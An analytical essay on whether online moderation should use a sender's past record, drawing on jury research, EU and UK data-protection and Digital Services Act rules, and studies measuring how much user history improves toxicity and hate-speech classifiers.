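### Can a service keep the record out of the finding?

Rule 404(b) governs evidence at trial, so detectives investigating a burglary can still start with known burglars, and a judge can still give a repeat offender a longer sentence. Some people want moderation to work the same way, with reviewers using a sender's record to decide which messages to read first and how severe a penalty should be, but not whether a message broke a rule. Meta's penalties fit this approach, since its restrictions get longer as strikes accumulate.

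This middle position is attractive because it uses the sender's record but applies the same standard to everyone's words. It depends on whether reviewers who know about a record can ignore it when they decide.

For *On the Inefficacy of Limiting Instructions*, Wissler and Saks (1985) ran mock trials in which jurors were told to use the defendant's record only to judge his honesty as a witness. The jurors seem to have used it to judge his guilt instead. The type of record made no difference to how honest they thought he was, but it did affect how often they convicted him. They convicted most often when the earlier conviction was for the same offence as the current charge.

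Eisenberg and Hans (2009) studied real trials in *Taking a Stand on Taking the Stand*. When the evidence was neither very strong nor very weak, juries that knew of the defendant's record were significantly more likely to convict, according to FindLaw's *The Costs of Testifying in One's Own Defense*. Yet these juries did not rate the evidence as stronger, as Dorf on Law's *Prior Convictions at Criminal Trials* (2009) points out. They apparently needed less evidence to convict a person with a record. Similarly, a service that lowers its threshold for a sender with a record needs less evidence to act against that sender.

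Those jurors may have been reasoning sensibly, since Bayes' rule also requires less new evidence when the prior is higher. The results can't distinguish such reasoning from prejudice. This doesn't matter for the middle position, because the record affected the verdict either way.

The effect does not appear in every study. In the mock civil trial described in *This Is Your Sword*, a witness's earlier conviction did not directly affect the outcome or the witness's credibility, although it changed how the jurors reasoned. A civil trial resembles moderation less than a criminal trial does, because the jurors are not deciding whether the person with the record committed an offence.

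Judges also find it hard to keep to this distinction. In May 2026 the committee that advises on the federal evidence rules recommended a stricter test for using a defendant's past convictions to attack his honesty as a witness. Its chair, Jesse Furman (2026), explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts had misapplied the existing test and admitted convictions that were similar to the crime charged or otherwise inflammatory. Similar convictions did the most damage in Wissler and Saks's experiment.

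A moderation service has an advantage over a court because it can control what the reviewer sees and when. The reviewer can read the message and its conversation, enter a decision, and only then see the sender's strikes to choose a penalty. This extends de Laat's proposal slightly by bringing the warnings back once they can no longer affect the finding. The order of the queue could still reveal a sender's record if reviewers know that repeat offenders come first. Mixing in randomly chosen messages and shuffling each batch would help.

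Hiding the record from reviewers has no effect when a program makes the decision. ClueBot NG, a Wikipedia bot, scores edits using about 300 features and undoes those above its threshold without human review. De Laat discusses it under selection and gives it a hit rate of 100% "by definition", because it undoes everything it selects. But selecting an edit this way also decides that it was vandalism, so if past warnings contribute to the score, they help make that decision. The same is true of Anthropic's enhanced filters if they block a prompt before a person has looked at it. A service that wants to keep the record out of automated findings needs two models, one that uses the record to order the queue and another that decides without it.

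The separation also has a drawback, because using the record for triage is only worthwhile if the reviewer has information that the classifier lacked. In the earlier example, a reviewer who sees only the same ambiguous words can't tell the 2,000 violations from the 900 harmless messages flagged with them, and would have to clear them all or remove them all. This drawback is small if the surrounding conversation settles most cases. Otherwise, the service must either let some real abuse through or allow the reviewer to read more of the sender's history.

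De Laat gives an example from his own patrolling in which the discussion about an edit was enough to judge it, and the editor's record would have been a poor substitute. He restored several paragraphs that an editor had deleted without comment, then learnt that the deletion followed an agreement on the article's discussion page. He apologised and undid his own change.

Reviewers can't recognise grooming without reading the sender's earlier messages. A service can handle this by stating in advance which of its rules concern patterns and which concern single messages. When a rule concerns a pattern, as a rule against grooming does, the earlier messages are part of the alleged violation. The reviewer still doesn't need to see unrelated history, such as an old suspension for swearing.

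Some cases will still be borderline, such as that of the man who says he posted the address by accident. For these, a service could borrow from Rule 404(b), which since 2020 has required prosecutors to state in writing, normally before the trial, why they want to use a past act and how it supports a permitted purpose. The service could require reviewers to write down what a sender's history is supposed to settle before they open it, for example "whether he had posted this address before". "Whether he is a troublemaker" would not be good enough. The requirement would slow reviewers down, so it would suit serious or contested cases better than routine ones.

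## The case for collecting and keeping less

Even if reviewers have to write down why they want to open a user's history, the company still stores it. People who take the privacy view object to that storage. They may agree that a record improves detection and that careful reviewers can use it fairly, but they would rather the service had never collected the messages, or had deleted them. Most of the people affected have done nothing wrong. On a service where one message in 500 breaks a rule, a two-year archive consists almost entirely of harmless messages, kept so that the service can search for the few that break one.

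### What can happen to a stored history

Attackers can steal data that a service keeps. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that attackers had compromised a customer-support contractor and might have obtained photos of identity documents from about 70,000 users. Those users had sent the photos to appeal against decisions about their age, so the data existed only because of a safety measure.

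A court can also demand messages a company has stored, and can make it keep messages it had promised to delete. In May 2025 the American court hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT's output logs, including chats that users had deleted. The duty to preserve new chats lasted until late September. OpenAI said the order did not affect business customers with zero data retention, under which it keeps neither prompts nor replies after processing them and so has none to hand over.

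A company may also find another use for the data it keeps. In 2022, Twitter agreed to pay a $150 million penalty after the US Federal Trade Commission accused it of using phone numbers and email addresses that it had collected for account security to target advertisements. More than 140 million users had provided these details.

None of these cases involved strikes or moderation scores, but a conduct record carries the same risks. A leak of it would be worse in one respect, because it contains accusations, some of them mistaken, without the conversations that might explain them. Encryption and strict access rules reduce the risk of theft, but they offer less protection against a court order or a change of business plan, because the company can still open the files.

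### What a history reveals

A long run of messages can show things about a person that no single message does. For *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records*, Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues (2018) recruited 683 patients at an American emergency department who agreed to share their Facebook posts and medical records, 114 of whom had a diagnosis of depression. The researchers trained a program to identify the depressed patients from what they had written before their first diagnosis. It reached a ROC-AUC of 0.69, where 0.5 is guessing, about as accurate as a screening questionnaire.

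The signs of depression included loneliness, hostility and frequent references to oneself. A habit of writing that way over months is weak evidence of depression, though nobody could diagnose it from one post containing the word "I". The program would be poor at diagnosis, but a company or an insurer could still use it to sort people, and those sorted wrongly might never find out.

One result suggests that a retention limit would not solve the problem. When the researchers used only posts from the last six months before the diagnosis, the figure rose to 0.72, so deleting older posts would not have hidden the patients' depression.

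Such inferences have also become easier to make. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked the models to guess eight attributes, including age, income and place of residence but not health, politics or sexuality. GPT-4, the best model, matched the human annotators' labels on its first guess about 85% of the time, without being trained for the task.

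A moderation team doesn't need to know any of this, but anyone who holds the history can work it out. A list of strikes reveals far less, though it can still be sensitive. A strike for discussing self-harm suggests something about a user's health, and a strike for sexual solicitation may suggest something about their sexuality.

### People who think someone is watching

Privacy advocates also argue that people who know a service is scoring them will avoid lawful subjects. The best-known evidence concerns government surveillance. In *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), Jonathon Penney counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism from January 2012 to August 2014. In June 2013, newspapers revealed the scale of internet monitoring by the US National Security Agency. Views of the articles then fell by roughly 20 to 30%, and their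 upward trend reversed. Comparison articles on less sensitive subjects did not show the same pattern.

Reading an encyclopedia article about terrorism is legal, so the fall in reading looks like the kind of caution that privacy advocates fear. But Penney measured reading rather than writing, and people probably fear an intelligence agency more than a comment moderator. He also couldn't randomly assign who saw the news, so some of the fall may have had other causes.

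A service also wants some people to hold back, such as a user who deletes an insult before posting it because he already has two strikes. Abuse silences people too, because someone who gets many insults whenever she posts may stop posting. Keeping records could therefore increase or reduce the amount of lawful speech on a service, and we can't tell which from Penney's study.

The kind of record a service keeps probably matters. Users who know that it counts dated strikes can read the rules and stay within them, but if they know that a program combines everything they have ever written into a score they can't see, they have to guess which of their jokes will count against them.

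### What the GDPR requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows services to keep and use records of their users only if they can justify doing so. The United Kingdom has its own version, which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces. In the EU, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national regulators and publishes guidelines on interpreting the law.

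The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or behaviour. A classifier that scores only the words of a message is probably not profiling the author, because it evaluates the message. Roblox's Sentinel clearly is profiling users, because it combines each user's recent scores to find possible groomers. Deleting the result immediately doesn't change this. The ICO's *What are profiling tools and what personal information processing do they involve?* classes both a one-off check when someone sends a message and a continuously updated risk score as profiling.

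Any use of personal data also needs a legal basis. In draft guidelines, EDPB (2025) considered "legitimate interests" the most suitable basis for a service that voluntarily looks for illegal content. The service must show that its interest is legitimate, that less intrusive means wouldn't achieve the same result as effectively, and that users' interests don't outweigh its own. Users' reasonable expectations and the presence of children both count in this balance.

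Purpose limitation means that a company must say why it is collecting data and may not later use the data for an incompatible purpose. This rules out much of what worries privacy advocates, such as using safety data to sell advertisements, but it allows some new uses. The ICO's *How do we define our purposes for profiling and ensure data minimisation?* gives the example of a service that already stores strikes, bans and blocks by other users, and wants to turn them into a reputation score. The service concludes that the new purpose is compatible with the old one because both concern enforcing its rules, the consequences for users are similar, and human review and appeals remain available, though it must still tell users about the new purpose.

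Under the principle of data minimisation, the service may process only the data it needs. If a moderator can decide accurately from the content, the service must not use other information about the account (ICO's *How do we ensure data minimisation in our content moderation?*). It may use previous posts or past violations if it can show that it needs them, for example to make accurate decisions. To count as necessary, the data needn't be absolutely essential, but it must be "more than just useful or desirable" (ICO's *How do we demonstrate our compliance with our data protection obligations?*).

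European regulators have slightly softened their position on services' use of personal data. In its 2025 draft, the EDPB wanted services to avoid using any personal data, as far as possible, when they looked for illegal content. After reading 33 responses, more than half from companies and business associations, the board amended that part to acknowledge that detecting illegal content often requires personal data (EDPB (2026)). Services can now more easily defend using some personal data, but they still have to explain why they need two years of it.

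The law sets no fixed period for keeping data. A service has to choose a period it can justify, review it, and erase or anonymise the data when that period ends. ICO's *How long should we keep personal information for* forbids keeping data indefinitely "just in case" it proves useful. That is a problem for anyone who wants to keep every message because they can't predict which will matter.

### Sensitive facts that nobody was looking for

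Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data that reveals a person's health, political opinions, religion, ethnic origin or sexuality, among other things, unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent. Another is for data that people have manifestly made public themselves, which may include some public posts but not private chats. A third is for processing that is necessary for a substantial public interest and has a basis in law.

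The ICO is less strict than the EU's Court of Justice about whether an archive of ordinary messages falls under Article 9 merely because someone could infer these facts from it. The ICO says a service is probably not processing sensitive data if a moderator happens to notice a user's religion while reviewing their activity, and neither set out to learn it nor treats the user differently because of it. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court held that Article 9's prohibition applies whether or not the company is trying to obtain the sensitive information.

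On the stricter reading, a service with two years of someone's private messages almost certainly holds sensitive data about them. One respondent to the EDPB's consultation objected that applying Article 9 to data processed incidentally could make it harder to remove illegal content. The worry is reasonable because even a words-only classifier has to process messages about illness and religion. But the classifier can discard each message after scoring it, whereas an archive keeps the messages together, which lets someone draw inferences from them.

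### When a score becomes a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone, if they have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. Companies used to have the easy answer that the computer only produced a score and somebody else made the decision.

The Court of Justice rejected that answer in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it her score. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, neither company would have been responsible for an automated decision, since SCHUFA didn't refuse the loan and the lender didn't calculate the score.

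The EDPB's draft applies the same test to moderation. If a reviewer draws strongly on a program's recommendation when deciding whether to remove something, the law treats the decision as automated, even though a person clicked the button. For example, if a reviewer suspends 498 of 500 accounts that a program has marked "high risk", after a few seconds on each, the program has probably made those decisions. The reviewer makes the decisions if the program only puts messages in order and the reviewer judges each one without seeing the score. This gives services another reason to hide the sender's record from reviewers until they have reached a finding.

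Article 22 applies only when the effects are serious. Removing one insult from a comment thread will rarely be serious enough, but closing the account through which someone earns a living probably will be. The EDPB thinks suspensions for repeated misuse are likely to affect people's rights significantly.

Even then, the restriction has exceptions, including one for decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. In its final guidelines, the EDPB recognises content moderation as a substantial public interest and treats the Digital Services Act as providing those safeguards. The EDPB added this to the part about handling reports of illegal content, so a platform that automatically suspends people for mere rudeness can't safely rely on it.

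People also have a right to a genuine explanation of the logic and result of these decisions. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* reports that the Court of Justice confirmed this right in a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. If a user's record raised a message's score, telling them "our system detected a violation" would explain little.

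The United Kingdom has since loosened its rules. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which allow automated decisions more freely unless they involve sensitive data. The current text of the UK GDPR's chapter *Rights of the data subject* still requires companies to tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, contest the decision and have a human intervene. This moves the protection from before the decision to after it, so a British platform has more freedom to let a program suspend someone but needs staff who can correct mistakes.

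The EU may move partly in the same direction. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. It would reword Article 22 as a list of circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed, and let a company argue that such a decision is necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The EDPB's final *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*, which the board adopted on 17 September 2026, are still based on the existing article.

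### The record that the Digital Services Act requires

To comply with EU law, a large public platform must keep some record of its users' past behaviour. Article 23 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) says that online platforms "shall suspend" users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, for a reasonable period and after a warning. (The EDPB's draft says in one place that the article "allows" this, but a footnote gives the mandatory wording.) Without a record, a platform can't tell who posts such content frequently or whom it has already warned.

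The tests of number and proportion described earlier need only two counts, so the record can be small. A platform can establish that 12 of a user's 400 posts were illegal without keeping the text of the other 388. It should also consider how serious the illegal posts were and the user's intentions, if it can identify them.

The duty is also narrow. It covers only manifestly illegal content, and most insults are legal. It doesn't apply to very small companies, or to email and private messaging, because it covers only services that publish what users write. A private conversation with a chatbot isn't published either, so an AI provider probably can't use Article 23 to justify keeping its users' chats.

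Two other duties require a platform to keep some evidence for a while. Under Article 17, it must give the user a clear statement of reasons for a removal, including the facts it relied on and whether it used automated means. If the user's past strikes contributed to the decision, they are presumably among those facts, and the platform should mention them. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain and requires qualified staff to supervise the response. A platform that deleted the disputed post after a week would have trouble reviewing the complaint.

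The DSA leaves the GDPR fully in force. In *Without Prejudice to What?*, Wünschelbaum argues that companies and courts should use the GDPR's tests to balance the two laws, and that users' reasonable expectations depend partly on what other laws require. By that reasoning, users should expect a platform to count their illegal posts but have less reason to expect it to keep everything else they wrote.

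The reason for keeping data also affects whether a user can have it deleted. People can object to processing that rests on legitimate interests, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. This right to object doesn't cover processing that the law requires.

| What the platform keeps | Probable legal basis | Can the user object? | Can the user have it erased? |
|---|---|---|---|
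| A count of manifestly illegal posts | Legal obligation (Article 23) | No | Not while Article 23 requires it |
| Strikes for breaking the platform's own rules | Legitimate interests | Yes | If the objection succeeds or the platform no longer needs them |
| Old messages, for use in detection | Legitimate interests | Yes | If the objection succeeds or the platform no longer needs them |

The last two rows will often have different outcomes, although they look the same. A platform can easily explain why someone it suspended last month shouldn't be able to erase the suspension from his record, but it would find it harder to explain why it must keep the harmless messages of a user who has never had a strike.

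Users can also have inaccurate data corrected. This matters a lot for new users, because one mistaken strike can distort a short record. The EDPB stresses accuracy when it discusses suspensions.

### Would a strike count be enough?

Suppose a platform with public comment threads wants to keep two years of everybody's messages to detect insults. A user who writes 20 messages a day will write 14,600 in that time. If 0.2% of them break a rule, about 29 do, and the platform will store roughly 14,570 harmless messages from that user. A complete list of the user's strikes would have at most 29 entries.

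The platform should first state a purpose it can measure, such as "catch more of the insults in public threads without wrongly flagging more comments". "Safety" is too vague to test. It can then build several versions of its classifier, each using a little more information than the last, and set the thresholds so that the same share of each version's flags is correct. The results might look like this (the figures are invented).

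| Information the classifier uses | Insults caught, out of 1,000 | Extra data stored for a user who writes 20 messages a day |
|---|---|---|
| The message | 700 | None |
| The message and its thread | 780 | None |
| The same, plus dated strikes | 810 | A few entries |
| The same, plus 30 days of messages | 820 | 600 messages |
| The same, plus two years of messages | 822 | 14,600 messages |

With these figures, a strike count is enough, even though the full archive catches 12 more insults in every thousand. A law that looked only at effectiveness might let the platform keep the archive, but the platform also has to show that the intrusion is proportionate. The ICO contrasts a serious threat to children with a small number of fake accounts that do little harm, and most insults are much closer to the fake accounts.

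A count of past strikes might not always be a good substitute for old messages, since it doesn't show how a person uses words. Suppose a system caught far fewer violations using the strike count than using messages, and caught 900 with 30 days of messages and 905 with two years. Keeping the two-year archive would still not be justified, because one month does nearly as well.

The same test applies to the strikes. If using them had not helped the classifier catch more than the 780 insults it caught from the message and its thread, the platform should have left them out of the classifier. It could still keep them to decide on penalties, which is a separate purpose.

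Old comments on a public platform usually stay online because their authors want them there, so the platform already has the text, and deleting it would annoy people. The platform still needs to justify the new use of analysing those comments to judge their author, and any plan to keep comments that the author has deleted. If it also wants old messages to train the classifier, it can take a sample from many users and remove the names. But the Reddit study suggests that removing names doesn't make a long series of comments anonymous, so short, unconnected extracts would be safer.

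The test is likely to give a different result for grooming. A man who asks thirty children which school they go to may have no strikes, so counting strikes would miss him. In one of the ICO's examples, a gaming platform that has relied on users' reports decides it needs a profiling tool to find groomers. It uses the tool only in its forum, has people check the results and reviews every three months whether the tool works. Under the ICO's code for children's services, profiling should be off by default, but preventing child sexual abuse is a compelling reason to leave it on.

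Even this platform would have to show how far back its tool needs to search, and whether it could use a design that prevents its staff from reading the messages. If it later wanted to search the same messages for insults, it would have to repeat the test for that purpose.

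## Whether earlier messages improve detection

The earlier table of insults caught with and without a user's history used invented figures. Researchers have been measuring the real effect since at least 2013, mostly on Twitter. Most of the gains they found are small, and some of the larger ones shrank when the classifier was tested on users whose messages were not in its training data.

### Swear words and followers

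According to Chaudhry and Lease, in 2013 Dadvar and colleagues tried using the number of obscene words a user had previously written to help detect cyberbullying. A count like that can't distinguish a bully from someone who swears often but harmlessly.

In *Author Profiling for Hate Speech Detection* (2019), a version of a 2018 conference paper, Mishra, Yannakoudakis and colleagues used information about whom senders followed, rather than what they had written before. They used about 16,000 tweets that Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy had labelled as racist, sexist or neither and released in 2016. They linked two senders whenever one followed the other, and a program turned each sender's position in this network into 200 numbers, so that people in the same circles got similar numbers. A classifier that read only the tweets had an F1 of 83.8 out of 100. Adding the senders' numbers raised its F1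 to 87.6 overall and from 72.1 to 82.5 for sexist tweets.

A classifier that used only a numerical profile of each tweet's author had an F1 of 70.9 for sexist tweets, almost as high as one that used only the text. A classifier that combined the two correctly marked as sexist a tweet that said only that a woman's response was "pretty terrifying". The annotators had considered the wider discussion when labelling it, and Mishra and colleagues suggest that the author's profile acted as a substitute for that discussion. If so, a service could get some of the same benefit by analysing the conversation instead of judging people by their friends.

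Unsvåg and Gambäck (2018), in *The Effects of User Features on Twitter Hate Speech Detection*, tried ten simpler facts about an account, including its numbers of followers and likes, its profile settings and its owner's gender, which they guessed from names and descriptions. Adding all ten raised the average F1 (here on a scale from 0 to 1) from 0.83 to 0.86 for English tweets, but left it at 0.79 for Portuguese and 0.65 for German. Some smaller combinations did better. Profile settings raised the German score to 0.71, but the German test had only 103 tweets, and with so few, one of several combinations will probably seem to work by chance.

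The English gain also came with more false positives, as the classifier with account features wrongly flagged 275 harmless tweets, up from 164. It caught 1,048 of 1,444 hateful tweets, a recall of 73%. It's unclear how much recall improved, because the words-only classifier's recall is 43% based on the paper's count of correct and incorrect decisions but 58% in its table of results.

### One user and nearly 1,800 racist tweets

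Researchers test a classifier on messages it was not trained on. A common method is tenfold cross-validation, in which they divide the messages at random into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, then repeat until they have tested on every part.

The method can go badly wrong if a few people wrote most of the abuse. According to Chaudhry and Lease, Arango and colleagues found in 2019 that one user had written 96% of the racist tweets in Waseem and Hovy's collection and another had written 44% of the sexist ones. Arango's copy contained 1,851 racist tweets, so one person wrote nearly 1,800 of them. A random tenfold split puts about 1,600 of these in the training set and about 180 in the test set. The classifier can then score highly at detecting racism by learning one person's hashtags and phrases, and it may fail completely on racist tweets by someone else.

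Information about the author can make this worse. Mishra's network numbers are the same for every tweet by one author, so they almost identify the author. A classifier trained on hundreds of sexist tweets with the same numbers can predict the label of that author's next tweet without learning anything about sexism or communities.

This probably doesn't account for all of Mishra's results. The racist tweets in that copy came from only five authors, but the network numbers alone identified fewer than 1% of those tweets. Some of the five had no links to anyone else, and everyone without links got the same set of numbers, so the numbers couldn't tell them apart. The large improvement was for sexist tweets, which had 527 authors, many of them closely connected. A random split can't show how much of that improvement came from recognising communities and how much from recognising individuals.

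The usual remedy is to split by user, putting all of a person's messages in either training or the test, so that the classifier is tested only on people it wasn't trained on. This is stricter than real use, because a service handles messages from the same people every day and may already have ruled on their earlier posts. But a random split doesn't reproduce real use properly either. What the classifier learns about a person depends on which of their messages were randomly put in training, and some of those may be later than the message being classified. For familiar users, a fairer test would train on everything up to a certain date and test on what the same people wrote afterwards.

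### Twenty tweets of history

Chaudhry and Lease ran their experiment with both kinds of split, so their results show how much the choice of split matters. On three collections of labelled tweets, they compared a words-only classifier with the version described earlier, which also receives an average of the author's latest 20 tweets. The table gives the macro F1 scores.

| Collection | Tweets still available | By tweet: words only | By tweet: with history | By user: words only | By user: with history |
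|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 10,103 | 80.3 | 87.6 | 61.1 | 63.6 |
| Davidson | 18,027 | 69.9 | 70.0 | 68.8 | 68.6 |
| Arango | 5,469 | 82.0 | 84.6 | 75.7 | 76.1 |

The Davidson collection, described earlier, contains hateful, offensive and other tweets. The Arango collection combines Waseem and Hovy's tweets with the hateful tweets from Davidson, and limits each user to 250 tweets per class so that no single user dominates it.

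On Waseem and Hovy's tweets, history added 7.3 points when Chaudhry and Lease split the data by tweet, but only 2.5 when they split it by user. One likely reason is that each author's 20 tweets produce the same average every time, so a model can also use that average to recognise an author it saw in training. Splitting by user cut the gain on Arango's collection from 2.6 points to 0.4. On Davidson's, history added almost nothing even when the data was split by tweet.

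The words-only scores fell as well. On Waseem and Hovy's tweets, the words-only classifier lost 19 points when the split changed, far more than history ever added. It had apparently been recognising authors from their style and favourite subjects. A platform that wants to judge messages only by their words should therefore check whether its classifier does this, because leaving out the sender's name doesn't prevent it.

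In the stricter test, on tweets by unfamiliar people, the words-only classifier caught 33.2% of the sexist tweets and the one with history caught 35.4%. History therefore helped catch about 22 more of every 1,000 sexist tweets, but the classifier still missed about 646. Precision also rose from 59.2% to 63.7%, so the extra catches didn't come from flagging more harmless tweets. Chaudhry and Lease give no margins of error, so it is hard to say whether even this gain would recur with other users.

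They suggest that history helped little on Davidson's tweets partly because so much of it was missing. More than a quarter of those tweets came from authors with five or fewer tweets to download. But history barely helped with the other authors either. When they split the data by tweet, F1 rose only from 70.1 to 70.3 for authors with 16 to 20 available tweets.

A bigger problem is that Chaudhry and Lease downloaded each author's latest tweets at the time of their own study, so the "history" could have come after the tweet they were judging, perhaps by years. It might even have included that tweet if the author had posted little since, and Chaudhry and Lease don't mention removing it. A real moderation system can use only tweets posted before it makes its decision. Chaudhry and Lease acknowledge that the history should predate the tweet being judged, and explain that they wanted to use collections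 of tweets that other researchers already knew.

Missing data may also have hidden some of the benefit of using earlier messages. When the researchers collected the data, only six racist tweets from Waseem and Hovy's collection were still available, so they dropped racism from that test. Suspended accounts were missing too. The worst offenders may be the people whose history is most useful, and a study that depends on what is still online will tend to leave them out.

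Earlier messages improved detection in at least one case. A prolific author had tweeted a joke about why women's pay is lower, which was hard to classify from its words alone. An entry in the same person's timeline, "#FeminismIsAwful", made the meaning clearer. Using the timeline raised the classifier's accuracy for this author from 53% to 87%. This case isn't typical, because Chaudhry and Lease searched for such examples among the most prolific authors.

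### Better classifiers and real moderation records

Averaging words loses their order, so a classifier that processes whole sentences might gain more from a person's history. Kapil and Ekbal (2024), in *A Unified Multi task Learning Architecture for Hate Detection Leveraging User-based Information*, tested this with BERT, a language model that interprets each word from the words around it. Adding 200 earlier tweets per author raised macro F1 by 0.5, 0.2 and 1.1 points on three collections. They don't mention splitting the data by user, so even these gains may be too high.

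By comparison, training BERT on all three collections at once, without any information about authors, had already added 2.6 to 5.1 points. Kapil and Ekbal also tried adding tweets by three other users with similar accounts, along with similar tweets from elsewhere. These helped slightly more than the author's own tweets on all three collections, which is evidence against the idea that the gain comes from knowing that particular person's past.

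Another of their results suggests why history adds so little. They ran a hate-speech classifier on 50 earlier tweets from each author. On average, it flagged about seven for people who had posted hateful tweets and 2.5 for people who had posted neutral ones. The groups differ, but most of the first group's earlier tweets looked harmless, and the second group's histories contained flagged tweets too.

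*User-Aware Multilingual Abusive Content Detection in Social Media* describes a larger gain, on comments from the Indian app ShareChat. Its system had an F1 of 95.4, against 92.1 for the best ordinary language model tested. But the system didn't rely only on the user's balance of abusive and harmless comments. It also used likes, reports and the share of abusive comments under the same post, and it combined the votes of six models. History isn't necessary for a large gain here, since the system's average advantage over other methods was 9.5 points on a second collection with no user histories, compared with 4.1 on ShareChat. Likes and reports also arrive only after people have read a comment, so a filter that acts before publication couldn't use them.

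All of these studies used what people had written or facts about their accounts. *Context-Aware Content Moderation for German Newspaper Comments* (Krejca, Kietreiber and colleagues, 2025) tested a conduct record made by professional moderators. The record was a single number, the share of a user's other comments that moderators had left online. The data came from the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard*, whose moderators had deleted 62,320 of roughly 1.07 million comments. The researchers trained classifiers to distinguish the deleted comments from an equal number that had stayed online.

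The results below are for an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads a text one word at a time.

| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The comment | 66.1% |
| The comment and the article's title | 69.9% |
| The comment, the title and the user's record | 72.9% |

A record of past decisions therefore improved accuracy by three points, without anyone storing the text of old comments for that purpose. The title, which reveals nothing about the user, improved it by almost four. Accuracy is a reasonable measure here because about half the test comments were deleted ones, but that balance also makes the classifier look more useful than it would be on the newspaper's site, where moderators deleted only 5.8% of comments. If its error rates stayed the same there, its precision would be roughly 13% without the record and 14% with it. The newspaper would have to raise the threshold considerably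 before it could let either version delete comments.

Part of the gain may also come from how the data were produced. Krejca and colleagues kept test comments out of the record, but their formula doesn't exclude comments written after the one being judged. And if moderators could see that a user had often broken the rules, they may have been quicker to delete that user's next comment. The record would then help predict moderators' decisions, whether or not those decisions were right.

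### Chat within a single match

Context can help more when messages are short. In *Rainbow Six Siege*, a team shooting game from Ubisoft, chat lines average 3.2 words. "Well played" is a compliment after a win but an insult after a teammate has caused a loss.

*Towards Detecting Contextual Real-Time Toxicity for In-Game Chat* (Yang, Grenon-Godbout and Rabbany, 2023) presents ToxBuster, a classifier for lines of in-game chat. It uses BERT, and its input is the earlier lines of the match followed by the new one. BERT can take in only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so if the chat is too long, ToxBuster drops the oldest lines. It then labels the new line as harmless or as one of eight other classes, such as threats, insults or spam.

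The researchers trained and tested ToxBuster on 95,612 lines of chat from 1,392 matches, and three people labelled each line. They favoured matches with a lot of chat or a reported player, and about 32% of the lines were toxic. They varied which earlier lines ToxBuster could read, and trained each version five times.

| Earlier lines that ToxBuster could read | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 77.4 |
| The player's own | 78.9 |
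| The player's and their team's | 80.1 |
| Everything the player could see | 81.7 |
| Everything, including the other team's private chat | 81.7 |

(The paper prints 81.3 for the team's lines. That can't be right, because an F1 averaged over classes in this way can't exceed the midpoint of the average precision and recall, which is 80.3. The F1 and recall figures have probably changed places.)

In *Rainbow Six Siege*, adding the player's own earlier lines improved detection by 1.5 points. Repeated training runs without any history varied by about that much, so some of the gain could be chance. Adding other people's lines brought another 2.8 points, so most of the benefit came from the conversation. Yang and colleagues say earlier attempts had usually gained less than 1%, and they think the larger gain came from using the whole preceding chat instead of just the previous comment. *Context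 Matters* (2025), a study of replies on social media, also found that the surrounding conversation greatly improved detection over the reply alone.

When ToxBuster was given every line the player could see, labelling the lines by speaker improved its F1 from 81.7 to 82.4, and adding the team and intended audience raised it to 83.3. These labels don't identify anyone outside the match. The player whose line is being checked is always number 0, and the others are numbered by team and how recently they spoke. A game could use sender history this way and delete it when the match ends.

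On a second Ubisoft game, *For Honor*, the full version of ToxBuster improved on the version without history by about three points. It showed no significant gain on two other collections, with F1 going from 84.1 to 84.5 on chat from the game *DOTA 2* and from 94.5 to 95.5 on Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites. The *DOTA 2* data contained only messages addressed to all players, so it lacked discussion within teams. The people who labelled Civil Comments did not consider the conversation.

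That last explanation matters for every experiment of this kind, because a classifier is scored on how well it agrees with the people who labelled the messages. If the labellers judged each comment on its own, context can't help much to predict their answers, even where it would have changed a careful moderator's mind. If they knew about the author's past, history may look useful simply because it influenced them. Researchers who want to measure the value of history need labels from people who saw enough to decide correctly, and they should report what those people saw.

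Other improvements can matter more than either kind of context. When Yang and colleagues tested ToxBuster only on whether a line was toxic, it scored 85.4 on *Rainbow Six Siege* after training on that game, but 67.5 after training on news comments. They also read 100 toxic lines that ToxBuster had missed. Misspellings explained 65 of the misses, which a longer record of the sender wouldn't fix, and only five of the lines were toxic because of their context.

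Yang and colleagues then tried ToxBuster on a week of matches, with its threshold set for 90% precision. It flagged 82% of the players whom others had reported for their chat, and 29% of all players. The published percentages imply that only about 15% of the flagged players had a chat report. The other 85% may have been flagged correctly, because many players never report abuse and the game let them give only one reason per report, but the reports can't confirm this.

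Ubisoft's *Large Language Models for Toxicity Detection* (2025) says that ToxBuster now moderates chat in some of the company's games, but gives no error rates from live use. The experiments covered only what players had written in the current match, so they don't test records kept on a player over months.

### Language models as moderators

A modern language model given two people's past messages might detect that they always insult each other and have never complained. Few published tests compare such a model's decisions with and without the author's history.

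Krejca and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early model behind ChatGPT, a comment and the article's title and asked whether the comment should stay online. Its accuracy was 62.6%, and 63.1% when it was also given the user's record. With the record added, the number of times the model failed to give a usable answer rose from 63 to 158.

The disappointing result may have arisen because GPT-3.5 Turbo did not know what record was normal for a *Der Standard* user. For example, a figure of 94% of comments staying online is about average there, but in a prompt it sounds like a good record. The LSTM could learn this from thousands of examples, while GPT-3.5 Turbo was given none. Today's models are also far more capable, so the test is weak evidence about what they could do with the same information.

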